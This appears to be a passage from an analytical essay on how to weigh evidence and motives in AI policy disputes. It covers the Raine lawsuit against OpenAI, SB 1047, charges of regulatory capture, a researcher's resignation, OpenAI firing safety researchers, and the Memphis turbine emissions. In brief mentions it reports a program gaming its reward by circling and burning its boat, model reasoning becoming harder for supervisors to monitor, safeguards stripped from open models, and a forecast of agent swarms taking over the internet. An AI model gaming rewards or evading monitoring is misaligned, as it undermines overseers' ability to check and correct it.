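In the reply that Bloomberg quoted, Edelson did not dispute the count of referrals. He told CNBC, as Asianet Newsable reported, that OpenAI had ignored "all of the damning facts", beginning with his charge that it had rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing. That charge rests on company records and employees' testimony rather than the chats, so neither OpenAI nor the family could settle it by quoting the conversation.

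Outsiders couldn't check either side's account of the chats. The family's lawyers had chosen the excerpts that the public saw, and OpenAI had filed the transcripts under seal, so only the judge and the parties could read them. OpenAI said it did this because the material was sensitive. Privacy is a good reason to seal a dead teenager's conversations, but it meant the public couldn't verify what OpenAI said a "full reading" showed. On 17 December 2025 OpenAI added that the family wanted only part of the transcripts kept under seal, and that the company would follow the court's decision. The family's willingness to open more of the record is a small point in its favour, since people who had quoted misleadingly would have more to lose from publication, but the family may also have had other reasons.

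Publishing the chats would settle whether the quotations were fair, but not whether ChatGPT caused the death. Suicidal thoughts that began years earlier don't rule out that the chatbot made things worse, but it may also have made no difference. To decide, a jury would need medical evidence and testimony from people who knew Adam, as well as the chats.

No jury has heard the case. On 3 February 2026 a judge combined it with eleven others for joint handling, over the Raines' objection and with OpenAI's support (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). He paused all twelve until a judge was assigned to run them. By August Judge Ethan Schulman had taken charge and approved the plaintiffs' legal team (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Tech Justice Law expected four suits that it filed on 14 October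 to join the group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

On the same day, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. Those claims were public, including statements to parents and the age ratings on its app, so anyone can read them in full even if the chats stay private.

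### California's SB 1047

Because the bill is public, readers can check each disputed claim against its text. Some of the wording changed between the letters and the final vote, and this affects almost every disputed point. The best independent comparison is Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the governor's decision. It is friendlier to the bill than to its opponents, but it identifies places where the drafting was unclear.

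Y Combinator argued that because the bill created a penalty of perjury, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Section 22603(f) did require developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, "the nature and magnitude of critical harms" that a model "may reasonably cause or enable". But in California, prosecutors must prove that a person accused of perjury stated something as true while knowing it was false. A developer who fails to foresee a misuse doesn't know that the certificate is wrong, so Y Combinator's claim was false, and Wiener was right to reply that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." He also called the claim a "scare tactic", but the text of the bill can't support or refute that charge about motive.

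a16z defended a narrower statement, that the bill would impose criminal liability "in some cases". That was accurate. A developer who knowingly lied in the certificate could have faced prosecution, and Wiener said as much when he wrote that the liability was limited to people who intentionally lie to the government. a16z in turn granted that he was "generally correct" about perjury requiring purposeful conduct. The two sides agreed about the law by this point, though neither letter reads that way.

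In its remaining objection, a16z predicted that if company officers had to swear to uncertain judgements about risk, their lawyers would tell them to list every harm they could think of, making the certificates too padded to be useful. The firm cited research on financial reporting in which, above a certain level, more disclosure went with worse decisions by analysts. This is a reasonable criticism of the bill's design, but it is quite different from saying that developers could go to jail for an oversight. a16z overreached when it added that officers might be liable for omitting "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood", because the certificate covered harms that a model might *reasonably* cause. Brookings reported a further worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision, but pointed out that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges. The final bill replaced the perjury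 penalty with the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government.

Wiener's rebuttal was weaker on new civil liability. Under the heading "False claim that SB 1047 creates new liability for startups", he explained that people harmed by an AI model can already sue its developer under tort law, which lets injured people claim damages. That is right, and the firms had left it out. But a few lines later he described "the liability created by SB 1047" as narrower than existing law, so by his own account the bill created some liability.

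Wiener also wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". According to Brookings, the bill at that stage let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before anyone came to harm. The final amendments, at Anthropic's request, added the requirement that harm be imminent or have already happened. Wiener was therefore describing a milder bill than the one he had written. a16z was right that the penalties went beyond tort law. They could reach 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and the attorney general could seek a full shutdown or the deletion of a model.

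The firm's account of existing law also had a gap. The firm argued that tort liability for software is limited, and quoted a California ruling that a contract can bar negligence claims for "pure economic loss", meaning lost money without injury or property damage. SB 1047 addressed mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did more than $500 million in damage. Most victims of such an event would not have signed a contract with the developer, and many would have suffered more than a financial loss.

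Wiener wrote that the bill reached "only large labs, not startups". As a16z observed, it contained no exemption for startups. It had a size test, which a startup with enough money could meet. a16z also claimed that even young AI companies "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs, citing as evidence that many had raised more than that from investors. But only money spent on training a single model would have counted, not money raised. Wiener was right about nearly all startups but wrong to imply that none could be covered.

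The a16z argument about fine-tuning, which means adapting an existing model by training it further, was stronger than Brookings acknowledged. The firm wrote that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", which was literally true on 2 August. The bill then covered any company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost, so smaller companies could have reached that threshold as computing got cheaper. By the time Brookings wrote in September, the bill covered fine-tuning only if it cost more than $10 million, which largely resolved the objection.

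But the threshold was far higher than a16z's phrase suggests. The bill paired 10^26 operations with a cost of roughly $100 million, and at that rate 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $30 million. a16z also misapplied the threshold when it counted at least three existing models above it, naming Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. Its figures were for training models from scratch, but the provision applied to models made by fine-tuning one that the bill already covered. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations, so there was no covered public model to fine-tune and a16z should have counted no public models.

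a16z further claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. It relied on the bill's definition of a "covered model derivative", which included lightly modified copies and had no threshold. Brookings replied that the firm had misread the definition of "developer", which determined who had duties under the bill. Brookings had the better reading. A long list of derivatives makes the original developer's responsibilities wider, but it doesn't turn everyone who edits a copy into a developer.

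The bill required developers to be able to perform a "full shutdown" of a model. Open-source developers publish their models for anyone to download and alter, and they can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher, argued that the requirement would kill open-source AI. Wiener replied to such fears that the requirement "only applies to models within the control of the developer", and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear".

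After the amendment of 20 June, the shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047 covered any derivative "controlled by a developer" and also "a covered model", with no mention of control. Derivatives included unmodified copies, so Wiener could argue that a downloaded copy was a derivative outside the developer's control and therefore exempt. a16z could argue that a released model was still a covered model, and that legislators must have left out "controlled by a developer" there on purpose. The firm was right that the text did not support Wiener's flat assurance that downloaded copies were exempt, but it was too confident in its own reading, which Brookings treated as one of two possibilities. Legislators settled the matter in August by adding "controlled by a developer" to the words about covered models.

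Other parts of the dispute over open source survived the amendment. Brookings noted that a jury might still find that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions fell short of reasonable care, since determined people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Wiener's claim that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open-source development was therefore too strong. On the other side, a16z argued that every model would need a shutdown switch, because the duty began before training and nobody could know in advance whether a model would be covered. This is hard to believe of a $100 million project, since developers plan their computing and budgets before they start.

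**Leaving California.** Y Combinator claimed that companies outside California would be "free from this burden". Wiener answered that the bill, like California's data privacy law, applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, but he didn't quote a provision. a16z replied that there wasn't one, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders unless legislators say otherwise. a16z had a point about the wording that Wiener did not answer in his letter. But a developer that moved to Texas and kept selling to Californians might still have been covered. Brookings did not examine the question, and a court might have had to decide it.

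The legislature passed the amended bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The amendments had dealt with the perjury penalty, the vague standard of assurance, the lack of a minimum cost threshold for fine-tuning and the shutdown wording. Reading the bill accurately could not have resolved every objection, such as the one from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that it addressed hypothetical risks. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

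### Checking a quotation

1. *Find the source.* Look for the original document, with a date and a page or section number. The exchange over SB 1047 has an example of what happens without one. Wiener quoted a16z as saying that the bill would impose civil and sometimes criminal liability "on model developers". In its reply, a16z quoted its own statement as ending "on startups and their founders". Neither letter gives a title or a date for the statement, so a reader can't tell whether a16z made the claim twice or one of the letters misquotes it. The difference matters, because the first version is accurate and the second is true only of startups that meet the size test.

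2. *Restore the context.* Read to the end of the sentence, then the sentences on either side. In a law or a contract, look up the defined terms too, and find out who has the duty. For a bill, check which version was current when the person spoke. California publishes each amended version with its date, so a reader can compare the June text of SB 1047 with the August one in a few minutes.

3. *See whether the meaning changes.* Write down what the short quotation led you to believe, then what the full passage supports. Often nothing changes, and the cut was ordinary editing. When Wiener turned Y Combinator's "could go to jail" into "will", the claim about failing to foresee misuse was false either way. The same change of verb matters more for the ban on open-source AI, because a bill with an ambiguous shutdown clause *could* have discouraged open releases even though it would not certainly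 have ended them.

4. *If the source is closed, say so.* Name who holds the text and who asked for it to be sealed, and report each side's description as a description. In the Raine case, that means writing that OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals, without adding that ChatGPT's replies were therefore safe, and that the family describes harmful replies, without adding that they were typical. Then check the docket for a ruling on the seal, since a court can open some pages and leave others closed.

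## Statements about the critics' motives and conduct

Companies and officials often answer warnings about AI by saying that the critic wants publicity, money or a favourable law, or broke a rule by speaking out. The charge may be true and worth knowing, but it doesn't answer the warning. If a plumber who would earn money by replacing a boiler warns that it is about to fail, the owner has a good reason to call a second plumber, but the first plumber's earnings don't affect the boiler's condition.

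The commonest charge of this kind is regulatory capture, usually by frightening governments into passing rules that only large companies can afford.

### Clark, Sacks and Amodei in October 2025

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look hard at modern AI, Clark wrote, find "a real and mysterious creature". He wrote that he was "deeply afraid".

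Clark gave reasons others could check. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles and setting its boat on fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, showed more signs of awareness that it was an AI tool than earlier models had. AI systems had also begun to write some of the code for their successors. Clark wanted the public to "force" companies to share economic data, monitor harm to users' mental health and publish details about systems whose goals differ from what people want.

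David Sacks, then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar, replied on X without mentioning the boat, the model's behaviour or the code. "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," he wrote, and called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

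Sacks had made a fuller argument in May 2025 on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic hyped them to a level "that there's simply no evidence for". He suspected "an agenda". His claim about evidence addresses the warnings themselves, and anyone can test it. The suspected agenda would explain why Anthropic exaggerated, but only if it did exaggerate.

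One line in Clark's essay would have supported Sacks's case better than any he used. Clark wrote that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". On its own this sounds like a plan to exploit panic, but Clark went on to urge companies to listen to the public and to have transparency rules ready before a crisis came. Clark also questioned other people's motives, saying that some were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool. That spending is no better a reason to reject their view than the one Sacks gave for rejecting Clark's.

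Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which objected to "inaccurate claims" about the company's policy positions. He is most convincing on the charges that matter least to the dispute with Clark. Sacks had also accused Anthropic of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states. Amodei cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Anthropic's main model at the time less politically biased than most other major providers' models. On startups, he pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. To the argument that state laws would help China, he replied that selling advanced chips to China was the greater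 danger.

In his statement, he defended Anthropic's support for one California law and its opposition to a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected by 99 votes to 1. He didn't name Sacks, mention regulatory capture or fear-mongering, or address the charge that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the states' activity. Nothing in the statement helps a reader judge whether Clark had exaggerated. Neither man offered a list of state AI bills and the organisations that lobbied for each, which would have tested Sacks's charge.

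Amodei also argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they are among its most important customers. This is also an argument from motive, but it applies only to startups that build products on Anthropic's Claude models. Startups that train their own models are competitors, which are the companies that regulatory capture keeps out.

### Baker's criticism and the "DMV for AI"

Sacks made his 2025 charge of capture as the official who advised the president on AI rules, but he made his 2026 charges as an outside adviser and venture capitalist, and some reports get his position wrong. He announced on 26 March 2026 that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, a status limited to 130 working days a year, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* dates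 his exit to May. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside committee, and still held that post in September. Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the new czar on 4 October, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei's warnings had fed a public backlash, particularly against data centres, and that Amodei should be "a more positive advocate for his own industry". Baker was criticising the warnings' effects, which could be bad even if the warnings were accurate. Amodei replied that he had been "about equally balanced" between risks and benefits, as The Indian Express (2026) reported. He said that people distrusted the technology industry anyway, and that the fairest criticism was that AI companies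 had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Counting his statements about risks and benefits would help test his claim of balance, but neither he nor Baker gave a count.

Amodei also complained that Silicon Valley treats all regulation as regulatory capture, when many people see it as a limit on corporate power. Sacks answered that rules often come about because wealthy industry groups persuade governments to write the rules they want. Both descriptions fit some rules, so the two men can't get much further without discussing a particular one.

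That month Sacks attacked a proposal for a "FINRA for AI", named after the body through which the US securities industry regulates its own brokers. He said that Amodei and "Demis" (apparently Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind) were behind it. He called the self-regulation a "fig leaf" for an agency that would report to the government and approve models before release. He predicted that this "DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor-vehicle offices notorious for their queues, would become "pure regulatory capture".

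This argument is better than the one Sacks made against Clark because readers can check it against the text of a proposal, but it is incomplete. A queue would delay Anthropic's models along with everyone else's, so the delay by itself gives Anthropic no advantage. The proposal would amount to regulatory capture if the delay did more damage to small developers, for example because a firm with one product and six months of cash can't survive a wait that would barely affect Google. To show that, Sacks would have to say which companies the rule covers and how much it would harm each of them.

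### Coxon's resignation

In his resignation thread of 8 September, Jacob Coxon anticipated the charge that warnings about AI are a marketing trick. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who chose their words carefully in public were frightened in private, according to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, which published the thread in Croatian.

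Anthropic did not attack Coxon's motives. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", had always been open about the risks, and would support a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace their releases together. The support for pacing releases addresses Coxon's complaint that the companies were racing. The claim about safeguards doesn't address his complaint that the industry's leaders were behaving irresponsibly, because a company can be more careful than its competitors and still be reckless. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and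 that Anthropic had no plan yet.

Sacks did go after the resignation itself. He suggested that it was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported, and he and his co-hosts raised the possibility of a coordinated "psyop" tied to election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI, according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article that defends Sacks, sets out the evidence:

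- The Wall Street Journal published its story at 7:46 pm Eastern time, about 18 minutes before Coxon posted, so somebody had briefed the newspaper in advance.
- Within about 15 minutes, staff of three groups that campaign on AI risk had shared the thread. They were Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.
- A fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn recommended grants in 2025 of $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

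The third grant the newsletter cites, of $1.635 million, was for the AI Policy *Institute*, but Wildeford works for the AI Policy *Network*, so linking him to the grant requires a connection between the two organizations. The newsletter's writer concedes that "No document shows Tallinn directing a post."

Coxon's own account confirms some of this. According to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Hindustan Times' reprint of the Journal's profile, he said that he decided on his own to leave and then took advice from friends and people in the AI safety community, who quickly spread his statements. Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had worked on his media appearances, and that he had answered "Not at all" when Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI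 Could 'Kill Us All'* relayed the report and noted that it did not challenge his claims about risk.

"Orchestrated" is probably accurate if it means that Coxon planned his publicity with experienced help, as companies do when they launch a product. But nobody has produced evidence that Tallinn or the three groups arranged the resignation. Arranging it would also have been an odd way for Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, to protect his money, since Coxon accused Anthropic by name, unless Tallinn expected new rules to hurt Anthropic's rivals more.

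The Fox answer is more damaging, because a person who misdescribes one thing may misdescribe another. Its effect depends on how much of the warning rests on Coxon's word. His claim that insiders are privately afraid rested on his word for about an hour and a half, until Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was right. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, publicly said much the same in a personal capacity.

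Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) quotes, in French, an unnamed speaker on *All-In* who asked what data or documents Coxon had brought that the public didn't already have. The question was fair and did not concern his motives. Coxon released no documents, and when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners he said, "No, not yet." He says he is not a whistleblower and only repeated in public what researchers discuss among themselves. His resignation is therefore good evidence about what some AI researchers believe and much weaker evidence that they are right. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he admired Coxon's courage but disputed his claims about the future.

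### The industry's calls to slow down, and Trump's replies

In an essay of 12 September, Amodei called for slower AI development, citing AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. Altman backed the call. On 14 September Trump replied with a series of social media posts in which he called himself the "Hoax Buster". According to ABC News, he wrote that only China was happy about the supposed conspiracy against AI, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". In another post he urged people not to "kill the Golden Goose".

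Vice President JD Vance gave reporters a different reason for suspicion the same morning. He said so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) reported. Trump thought the rules would ruin the companies that asked for them, while Vance suspected those companies would gain. A rule could hurt an industry and still help its strongest company, but neither man made that argument. Unless critics say which companies would gain and which would lose, they can suspect a company whatever its position, treating opposition to rules as protecting profits and support for them as evidence that it has captured the regulator.

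Trump also wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. Since it banned a model, the administration evidently thinks some AI dangers are real, even if it doesn't expect a robot takeover.

Sacks told CBS that it made no sense for Amodei to run Anthropic "if you think Frontier AI is going to end humanity", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. One explanation is that Amodei doesn't believe his own warnings. Another, which Coxon gave in his thread, is that Anthropic's leaders expect someone less careful to build the technology if they don't. Coxon thinks that is a bad reason to carry on, and he may be right. But even if Sacks is right about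 the inconsistency, Amodei could resolve it as easily by stopping work as by dropping the warning, and neither would change how dangerous the technology is.

Sacks seemed to accept this when he added, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He also wrote that the companies should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. KUNR took this as support for a slowdown, but he told CBS News that he did not want to stop and thought the risks manageable, so he was probably daring the companies to act. At a Politico event on 16 September he blamed public alarm on a "fear-mongering playbook", according to Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*. He also said there that developers would be liable if their products caused problems. That is a substantive reason for thinking new rules unnecessary, and people can debate whether existing liability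 law would cover a catastrophe without discussing anyone's character.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026 the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, OpenAI accuses them of passing sensitive information to others, including an outside evaluation group, without following its procedures, and says that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reported that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust".

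The researchers wrote to OpenAI's board that they had acted within their duties and that the dismissals were terrible for the colleagues who stayed. Korbak told the Associated Press that the complaint concerned how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send it something without the required approval. To check, outsiders would need to see the company's written procedure and the messages, and neither is public.

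Many AI models write out text that describes their reasoning before they act, and safety researchers read it for signs of trouble. In their letter to the board, the three also warned that this text may become unreadable to a human supervisor. OpenAI's complaint about procedure has no bearing on whether that warning is correct. A research manager at OpenAI wrote in an internal note that he fully agreed with their recommendations. In September the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had acknowledged that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

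The dismissals could make a lack of reported problems at OpenAI less reassuring, whoever is right about procedure. The remaining researchers may keep quiet if they think that raising a problem could get them fired.

### The charge that risk talk is a diversion

Some critics who want stricter rules also accuse AI companies of exaggerating catastrophe, for nearly the opposite reason. Kayser-Bril (2026) wrote *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the harms of automated decision-making. He argues that AI companies talk about the end of civilisation so that politicians pay less attention to discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that are already happening. He contrasts this new method with that of the tobacco companies, whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence about smoking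 by calling for more research.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, and none of them paused. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warnings of extinction and praising the companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken the Act. He admits he has no proof of a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. But events would probably have followed the same order if politicians had simply become worried after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

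Sacks and Kayser-Bril agree that frightening talk serves the companies, but Sacks thinks the companies want regulation and Kayser-Bril thinks they want to avoid it. Both could be right about the same company if it welcomes rules on distant catastrophes while resisting rules on the products it sells now. A reader could test for that by comparing the company's lobbying on the two kinds of law. Clark's essay is some evidence against it, because he asked the public to force companies to monitor harm to children and users' mental health. A company's position on a child-safety bill would be better evidence, since an essay commits a company to little.

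A simpler version of the charge is that warnings are advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. 404 Media made this point against Anthropic. It added that the charge of regulatory capture would be more compelling if it didn't come from Sacks and Musk, who had gained influence by working directly for the president. In a September letter calling for a treaty on superintelligence, the British politician Darren Jones mentioned suspicions of "marketing hype" before AI companies sell shares to the public. He argued that governments should step in whether or not the suspicions were right.

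### What a motive can show

People's motives affect how strongly their claims count as evidence. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of evidence as the probability of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company would publish warnings with a probability of 90% if the danger were real, and 60% if it weren't, because warnings make it look responsible. The ratio is 1.5, so a reader who had put the probability of the danger at 10% should move to about 14%. If the company were equally likely to publish warnings either way, the ratio would be 1 and the reader should stay at 10%. Learning that the company profits from its warnings can push the ratio down towards 1, but the reader would need evidence about the danger itself to go below 10%.

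Financial interest is also a reason to discount reassurances about AI risk. Sacks has invested in SpaceX, according to his firm's website, and SpaceX now includes Musk's AI business. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, describes his extensive AI investments and accuses him of steering policy to benefit the industry.

A speaker's motives are no reason to discount evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word. The attack on Hugging Face happened, whatever Amodei hoped to gain by mentioning it. His interests do matter in assessing his forecast that such a swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, because the forecast is a judgement.

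People usually give up less for a claim they don't believe, so a critic's sacrifices are useful evidence of sincerity. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before his shares would have vested, and that he still owned shares in OpenAI, the other company he accused. Neither fact fits a scheme to inflate the companies' value. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, mainly because of safety concerns, which is evidence against the idea that his warnings were advertising for the sale. But the Israeli newspaper Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) acknowledges that he might have planned the delay anyway. Anthropic kept its own sale on course, and its filing warns investors that its safety views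 could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This is weaker evidence of sacrifice, since companies list many possible dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The best evidence for or against a claim of regulatory capture is in the rules themselves. SB 53 is the obvious case, and it offers some evidence for each side. Anthropic helped to shape the law by proposing an early version of its exemption for small companies, which is the kind of influence Sacks complained about. But the exemption makes the law a poor way to burden startups, and it doesn't protect Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, far above the threshold.

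The law may benefit Anthropic in a subtler way. Anthropic already had a public safety policy, so the law's requirement to publish one adds little burden, and it stops large rivals from gaining an edge by publishing nothing. The public may benefit too, and a rule can be good even if a company likes it for selfish reasons.

The proposed testing body would be a harder test of Anthropic's motives, because getting approval before release could cost far more than publishing a document. Evidence of capture would include a fee that only the largest companies could pay, a board that included their executives, or an exemption for models already on sale. So would lobbying records showing that Anthropic supported strict tests for everyone and then opposed a version that spared small developers. If Anthropic backed the version that cost it more than its competitors, Sacks's charge would be much harder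 to defend.

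## Modelled and observed evidence, and the air in Memphis

A company that doesn't want to argue about its critics' motives can answer that there is no evidence of harm. This can mean that someone looked for the harm with a method that would have found it, and found nothing. It can also mean that nobody looked, that the method was too weak to detect the harm, or that the harm hasn't happened yet, as is true before any disaster. Readers tend to assume that there was a proper search, so it is worth asking what search was done.

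### What a clean result is worth

The likelihood ratio shows how far a clean result should reassure anyone. It is easiest to use with odds, which divide the chance that a claim is true by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. Updating on new evidence then takes one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person held before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should hold afterwards.

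In a hypothetical case, residents suspect that a plant's exhaust reaches their street, where a sensor always detects the plume when it arrives and never gives a false alarm. If the plume is real, the local winds would bring it to the sensor on one day in ten, so the chance of two clean days is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If there is no plume, both days will certainly be clean. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.81, and a resident who thought the plume was 50% likely to be real should lower that to about 45%. It would take 29 clean days to bring the ratio below 0.05, and probably more in practice, because the same wind often blows for days at a time.

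If the sensor were instead at a spot that a real plume would reach on nine days in ten, the laboratory report would look the same. But two clean days would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.01, and the same resident should lower their estimate from 50% to about 1%.

### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Colossus data centre in southwest Memphis in 2024 to train the chatbot Grok. The local utility offered 50 megawatts of power and the company wanted about three times that, so it brought in gas turbines and ran them without air permits. According to TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, published in August 2025, there were 35 of them, with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts. Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industry around it, lies two to three miles to the east. Gas turbines give off nitrogen oxides. One of these, nitrogen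 dioxide, can aggravate asthma, and the whole group helps to form ozone and fine particles farther downwind.

Exhaust can make people ill only if it leaves the stack, travels, and reaches them at a high enough concentration. In Memphis, the two sides mostly had evidence about different steps in this process.

The environmental groups started with estimates of what the turbines could emit. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents the civil rights organisation NAACP against xAI, cited manufacturers' data suggesting between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. TIME noted that this would be more than Memphis airport emits. The estimate is of potential emissions, and actual emissions depend on how many turbines run and for how long. It also doesn't show how much pollution people breathe, because a ton of gas from a tall, hot stack in a strong wind pollutes the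 air in the next street much less than a ton released at ground level on a still night.

Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, who supported the project, said in April 2025 that only 15 of the turbines were in use. SELC then flew over the site with a thermal camera and found heat coming off 33 of the 35. Running turbines are hot and idle ones aren't, so the images showed that the mayor's figure was wrong for the day of the flight and made the high estimate of emissions more plausible. xAI's local representative, Brent Mayo, told a permit hearing in April that planned upgrades would make xAI "the lowest-emitting facility in the country", but xAI had not yet installed them.

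Much of the reassurance about how the turbines' emissions affected the neighbourhood's air came from a model. A *dispersion model* uses a source's emission rate, the height and heat of its stack, and weather records to calculate the concentration of a pollutant at points downwind. Chunrong Jia, a professor at the University of Memphis, ran one, unpaid, at the request of the mayor's administration. He concluded that the turbines did not threaten local air quality if xAI's claims were accurate. *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality*, Hardiman's report for the Daily Memphian, included that condition in both its headline and its first sentence.

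Jia took his inputs from xAI's application to keep 15 turbines permanently, when there were more than 30 on the site. In a model of this kind, doubling the emissions roughly doubles the pollution that the source adds. The permanent turbines were also due to be much cleaner. The county's permit required *selective catalytic reduction* (SCR), which mixes the exhaust with ammonia and passes it over a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Turbines without SCR emit about ten times as much of these oxides, according to *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a later xAI site. Jia's model is therefore a fair guide to the plant xAI proposed, but not to the one it was running. He told the public that there was "huge uncertainty" in the work, partly because xAI had supplied the data.

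His team's later paper, *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* (Batbaatar and colleagues), combined three methods. The team first ran a dispersion model recommended by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), using the company's technical details and information about how many turbines were running. The model estimated that nitrogen dioxide would be well below national standards and that fine particles, which already exceeded the national limit, would increase by about 1%. The team then compared satellite estimates of fine particles before and after the data centre began operating on 1 September 2024, and found no significant change. Finally, they checked the model against samples a laboratory had taken in June 2025, and reported that the two "aligned closely" for four pollutants.

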